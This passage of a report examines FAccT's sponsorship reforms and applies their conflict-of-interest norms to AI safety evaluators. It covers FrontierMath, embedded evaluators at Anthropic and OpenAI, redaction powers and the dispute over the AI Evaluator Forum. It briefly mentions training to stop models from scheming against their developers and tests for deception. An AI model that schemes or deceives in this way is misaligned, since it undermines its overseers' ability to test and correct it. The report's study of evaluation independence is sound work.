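On the corrected figure, FAccT would have needed 80% more income from registration, rather than more than double. If it had kept the foundations' money and spent it all on essentials, registration income would have had to rise by about 24%. A conference limited to essentials was therefore feasible without company money, but it would have had no catering, speakers' fees or travel grants.

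That year FAccT spent $270,000, slightly more than companies gave it, on travel and accessibility grants, the community keynote and a programme for diversity scholars. FAccT pools its sponsorship, so nobody can trace a company's money to a particular grant. Still, the two sums show that it would be hard for FAccT to drop company sponsors and bring in more activists from poorer countries at the same time. Young and colleagues want a conference without company funding, but they do not estimate what the change would cost.

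The review also proposed that no sponsor should provide more than 20% of the sponsorship. DeepMind, Amazon, Sony AI and the foundation Luminate each gave $75,000, or 20.5%, so all four would have exceeded the cap. One more sponsor giving $10,000 would have brought each of them down to exactly 20%. The cap would do little to limit industry's total share, because five companies could give 20% each and provide all the money. To limit that total, Barocas and Hildebrandt suggested separate quotas for industry, foundations, government and universities.

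### What FAccT adopted

The recommendations still needed the Steering Committee's approval in August 2023. The table compares the main ones with FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* and other rules the conference has posted since.

| Recommendation | What FAccT does now | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering Committee members disclose their funding | Members publish statements and declare that they act as individuals | Yes |
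| State that accepting money is not endorsement | The policy includes this disclaimer | Yes |
| Hold a vote if two committee members object to a sponsor | Two objections from the Steering Committee trigger a vote | Yes |
| Have at least two sponsorship chairs, serving two years or more | Two chairs in 2026; terms last two years | Yes |
| Publish the budget online, with each sponsor's contribution | Chairs present a projected budget at the town hall and post the final one on FAccT's Slack | Partly |
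| Set aside town hall time for sponsorship | The budget is on the agenda | Partly |
| Publish the review and ask the community for comments | The review is online, with no sign of a formal consultation | Partly |
| Bar people from voting on a sponsor that employs or funds them, or on its competitors | No such rule in the policy | No sign |
| Limit committee members from one employer | No such rule in the policy | No sign |
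| Cap each sponsor at 20% and set quotas by sector | No cap or quotas in the policy | No sign |
| Cover essential costs from registration | No such commitment in the policy | No sign |
| Name sponsors as early as possible | No deadline in the policy | No sign |
| Share the attendee database with universities, government and civil society | The policy offers it only to sponsors giving $30,000 or more | No sign |

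FAccT mostly adopted the measures that required little sacrifice. The most serious gap is the lack of a rule on voting, because the review had found that a quarter of the Steering Committee had ties to likely sponsors. FAccT now publishes those ties, but a member who discloses a salary from a company can still vote on its sponsorship.

The voting rule also became less strict for new sponsors. Before the review, every new sponsor went to a vote. The posted policy applies the same rule to new and returning sponsors, so a new one can be accepted if fewer than two members object.

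Young and colleagues complained about company receptions. FAccT has partly addressed that complaint by ending its support for sponsors' events that are mainly for recruitment or brand promotion.

### Sponsors and opinion since the review

Meta was a sponsor again by 2025. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens to Shape the Future* (2025) lists nine sponsors: Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony, TikTok, Schmidt Sciences and Trustworthy Data Science & Security. Seven are companies, compared with six of eleven in 2021 and seven of ten in 2022. None of the foundations that sponsored FAccT in 2021 is on the list. ACM did not publish amounts, so industry's share of the money is unknown, but the list shows no sign of the move away from industry hoped for in the review.

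The approval process applies to one year at a time, so the decision to reject Meta in 2022 did not bind later committees. A public list of sponsors for the 2026 conference in Montréal is hard to find. The organisers may have named them at the event, but that would be too late for anyone deciding whether to go.

At the 2025 town hall, an attendee who raised concerns about corporate funding received a standing ovation. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *Taking Stock at FAccT*, found more disagreement when people could vote anonymously. Six people at a CRAFT session wrote the first 33 statements about the conference. Dudy and colleagues then opened an online poll in which community members could agree, disagree or pass on each statement and add their own. By 1 August 2025, 128 people had voted on a final set of 59 statements.

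| Statement about FAccT | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| It should not have big corporate sponsors | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| It should take only as much industry money as it needs to operate | 38% | 28% | 35% |
| It should invite more industry visitors but give them no platform | 43% | 17% | 40% |
| It should cut sponsorship by ending financial support for attendees | 3% | 72% | 25% |

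More voters opposed a ban on big corporate sponsors than supported one, but neither side had a majority. Voters agreed much more firmly that FAccT should keep paying for people to attend. Another statement, which 72% supported, combined calls for scrutiny of "corporate papers & narratives" and for more attention to people and topics outside the US and Europe, so it is impossible to tell which part people were voting for. No more than 50 people voted on it.

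The poll is weak evidence about the community as a whole because voters were self-selected, made up about 6.5% of the members of FAccT's main Slack channel, and could vote more than once from different devices. But it is a useful check on the standing ovation, which made the room look more united than the voters turned out to be, so Mouffe's warning about false consensus applies to critics of industry too.

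### How much came from the paper

Few of these changes can be credited to *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture*. The new author disclosures and the Executive Committee's statements came before the paper was published in June 2022. The letter of December 2021 is a more likely source. Barocas and Hildebrandt studied it and the exchange that followed, in which four members of the Steering Committee supported a call for a strict conflict-of-interest policy. Young, Katell and Krafft signed the letter, and they may have had more influence through it, and later through their work for the conference, than through the paper.

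Barocas and Hildebrandt list the paper among the writing they reviewed, but link it by name only to Recommendation 13, which was to invite work on sponsorship in the calls for papers, tutorials and CRAFT sessions. The 2026 call for papers has a section on "Power and practice" but does not mention sponsorship.

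## The same norms applied to AI safety venues and evaluators, 2025 and 2026

"Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference" is about AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination by hiring software. AI safety is a neighbouring field that mostly studies whether people can keep advanced AI under control. Applying the paper's norms to AI safety extends them beyond their original field, and some fit much better than others.

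### What the norms would change

AI safety researchers have their own events, such as the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, first held in Paris in February 2025, and the Alignment Workshops run by the research non-profit FAR.AI. They also hold workshops at NeurIPS and a similar conference, ICML. Companies sponsor both conferences, so even a safety workshop that turns down company money depends on a host that accepts it.

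The NeurIPS paper template already requires authors to declare their funding and competing interests, but only in the final version, so reviewers do not see the declaration. FAccT has the same gap. Stating what each party did at each stage of the research would add most when a company's staff help to test the company's own model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes several such projects with OpenAI, including one on training meant to stop models from scheming (secretly working against their developers). With a full statement, readers would know who chose the tests, who ran them and who approved the text.

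A recusal rule would be harder to apply. The review of FAccT's sponsorship recommended barring people from voting on sponsorship by their employer or its competitors. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI compete with one another, so an organiser who works for one of them could not vote on sponsorship by any of the three. If three of a workshop's five organisers worked for these companies, only the other two could vote. The rule would still be useful, because it would give workshops a reason to recruit more organisers without company ties.

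It is also less obvious who at a safety venue should get the programme space that Young and colleagues wanted for affected people. FAccT could invite job applicants or immigrants' groups, but a future loss of control over AI would affect nearly everyone and has not yet hurt anyone. A safety venue could more easily make room for people harmed by present systems and for critics who think the field exaggerates the danger.

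The proposed cap of 20% per sponsor can be applied to Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and builds tests for it, although Epoch is not a venue. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the size of most of its large donations. Between June 2022 and October 2026, the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch $47.8 million. Other donations with published amounts total $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of the total. With the other donations unchanged, the cap would have limited Coefficient Giving's donations to about $550,000 for the whole period. This would have made Epoch less dependent on one donor, but would have removed nearly all its donations.

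The last norm, covering essential costs from fees, works for a conference because attendees pay the fees. An evaluator's natural customer is the company it evaluates, so covering its costs from fees would increase the dependence on industry that the norm is meant to reduce.

### FrontierMath: a disclosure that came too late

Epoch's disclosure failed in one case. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper to say that OpenAI had supported the work.

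Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong, and TechCrunch reported the dispute. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had access to a large part of the problems and solutions, but not to a set held back for independent testing. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and solutions it could access.

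There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI's earlier, higher result came from a different version with more computing power, so the gap does not show cheating. The contributors still had a fair complaint, because some might have refused to write problems for a benchmark that OpenAI was paying for and could see.

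Readers of the o3 result needed to know that OpenAI had the problems and many of the answers, which a line saying "supported by OpenAI" would not have told them. FAccT's longer disclosure statement could have disclosed this, but only with the finished paper, and the mathematicians needed to know before they started work. Epoch would also have had to refuse the secrecy clause when it signed the contract, because no later disclosure rule could have released it from that clause.

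Epoch AI now says it is committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It lists OpenAI as a partner in developing FrontierMath and in two further FrontierMath projects in 2026. It gives amounts for most donations but none for its contracts with companies, so an outsider cannot work out how much of its income comes from the companies whose models it tests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

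The closest parallel to the Pymetrics audit is the work of outside evaluators at AI companies. These evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release, but in 2026 some became embedded evaluators, with staff-like access inside the company. The main reason for the change, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that some of the worst risks may arise before such tests, while a company is training the model or using it internally.

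Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI systems. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company provides their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

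Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part of this test. Anthropic also uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. This is a harder case because the two companies set up a joint business group in December 2025 to sell AI services.

Anthropic used its right to redact in METR's first large report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing,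 but they have to take much of the argument on trust.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access.

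Transluce controls its own report, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version, which includes those results, goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management sees them.

An unusual clause in Apollo's terms bars its evaluators from publishing what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms are from Apollo's announcement, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

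Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

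These terms are nonetheless better than some that evaluators accepted a few months earlier. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement that let Anthropic stop publication.

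| Evaluation | Company's power over the published report |
|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Anthropic could veto it or redact any part, but made no redactions |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
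| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Pymetrics paid its auditors but could not block their findings. In the first two evaluations in the table, the AI company being evaluated had more power over publication than Pymetrics did, even though METR does not take money from AI companies. A rule about payment alone would pass those evaluations and flag the Pymetrics audit. The change since the summer matters because it also concerns control over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade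 secrets. Both companies now allow evaluators to tell readers when redactions have affected a report.

### The dispute over the AI Evaluator Forum

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations, including METR and Transluce, that sets standards for outside evaluation. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. In September 2026 the Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, asking AI companies to use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". The letter had more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini.

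In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, who had co-written the 2025 article on industry influence in technology research, argues that the Forum's own members do not meet that standard. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a philanthropic adviser before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would react if charities funded by investors in BP and Shell paid for environmental inspectors.

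He does not show that these ties changed any evaluation, and says that the appearance of independence matters as well as actual independence. Similarly, the test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which he quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment "materially less".

METR's funding statement answers part of the criticism. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. But it uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies, which is worth money and which they could withdraw. The AI Evaluator Forum letter says companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. It also calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

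All these rules concern ties between an evaluator and a company, so they do not address Bak-Coleman's main point, which was about donors who own shares in the company. As METR describes it, its ban on donations also covers current employees, but not investors or former staff.

People involved with the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, and he looked for gaps in it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he notes that the standard's checklist covers whether evaluators "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. This omits recent jobs, finished consulting work and job offers. FAccT's disclosure statement covers past ties as well as current ones, and the journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months.

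Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the checklist question about simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures, so METR had not hidden the talks. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover a job offer without a specific question about it. The case shows a badly drafted checklist more than a concealed conflict. Still, a stricter rule would have taken that evaluator off the assessment instead of only telling readers about the problem.

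AEF-1 also leaves a gap for evaluators with ties to a competitor of the company they assess. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Goodfire would have to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules for American heart disease guidelines, under which a panel member with ties to a competing company can join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. That is close to the recusal rule proposed for FAccT, and the Forum could adopt such a rule without waiting for the companies.

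### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, after Altman's promise but before the programme started, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

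The researchers dispute this and say OpenAI put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three worried that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety. It is unclear from the public accounts who is right, since the company could have had a real security complaint and still have frightened other staff.

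This is an employment dispute, and as in Timnit Gebru's case at Google, sponsorship rules can do little about it. In its letter, the Forum asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators and to allow candid one-to-one conversations between evaluators and staff. It does not ask for similar protection for the employees in those conversations. They may need it more, because they could lose their jobs for upsetting OpenAI, while the evaluators work for someone else.

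The risk to employees also makes the limits on staff contacts more important. NPR reported that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management is unlikely to raise it if management will know beforehand, though a company has good reasons to control who discusses its secrets.

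### Access, expertise and donors

FAccT could reject Google's money and still operate, but an evaluator that rejects a company's terms loses access to unreleased models that only the company can supply. Even a well-funded evaluator therefore has a reason to maintain a good relationship with the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Bank supervisors have legal authority. The right to publish gives METR some leverage, since Anthropic would look bad if it ended METR's access after a critical report, but METR cannot compel Anthropic to show it anything.

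Excluding people with industry ties would also remove more expertise than it would at FAccT, because much of the knowledge of how companies train and test advanced models is inside those companies. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff. A ban on anyone who had worked for a developer in the previous three years would remove some of the people best able to notice a flaw in that developer's tests. METR has also said, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A narrower rule could keep people from assessing their own recent employer while letting them assess other companies, but the competitor problem would then return.

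Foundations are the obvious alternative to company money, but some of their donors have invested in the companies. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, led by Jaan Tallinn, with Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the other investors. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, which supplies most of Epoch's donations. Tallinn has given to Epoch directly and finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, a donor to METR and a FAccT sponsor in 2025. Epoch also holds some of its own reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, as part of a diversified portfolio.

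These investors may have wanted both to shape AI companies and to fund scrutiny of them, and an investment does not show that a donor interfered with any evaluation. Bak-Coleman expects his critics to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That removes the personal profit, but if the charity keeps the shares, its money for future grants still depends on the company's value. An evaluator funded by that charity would have an indirect interest in the company's success even if it had never received money directly from the company. Disclosing donors' large holdings would let readers judge this interest. METR also gets some public money, from Britain's AI Security Institute and from a contract with the European AI Office, though it describes the contract as a small part of its income.
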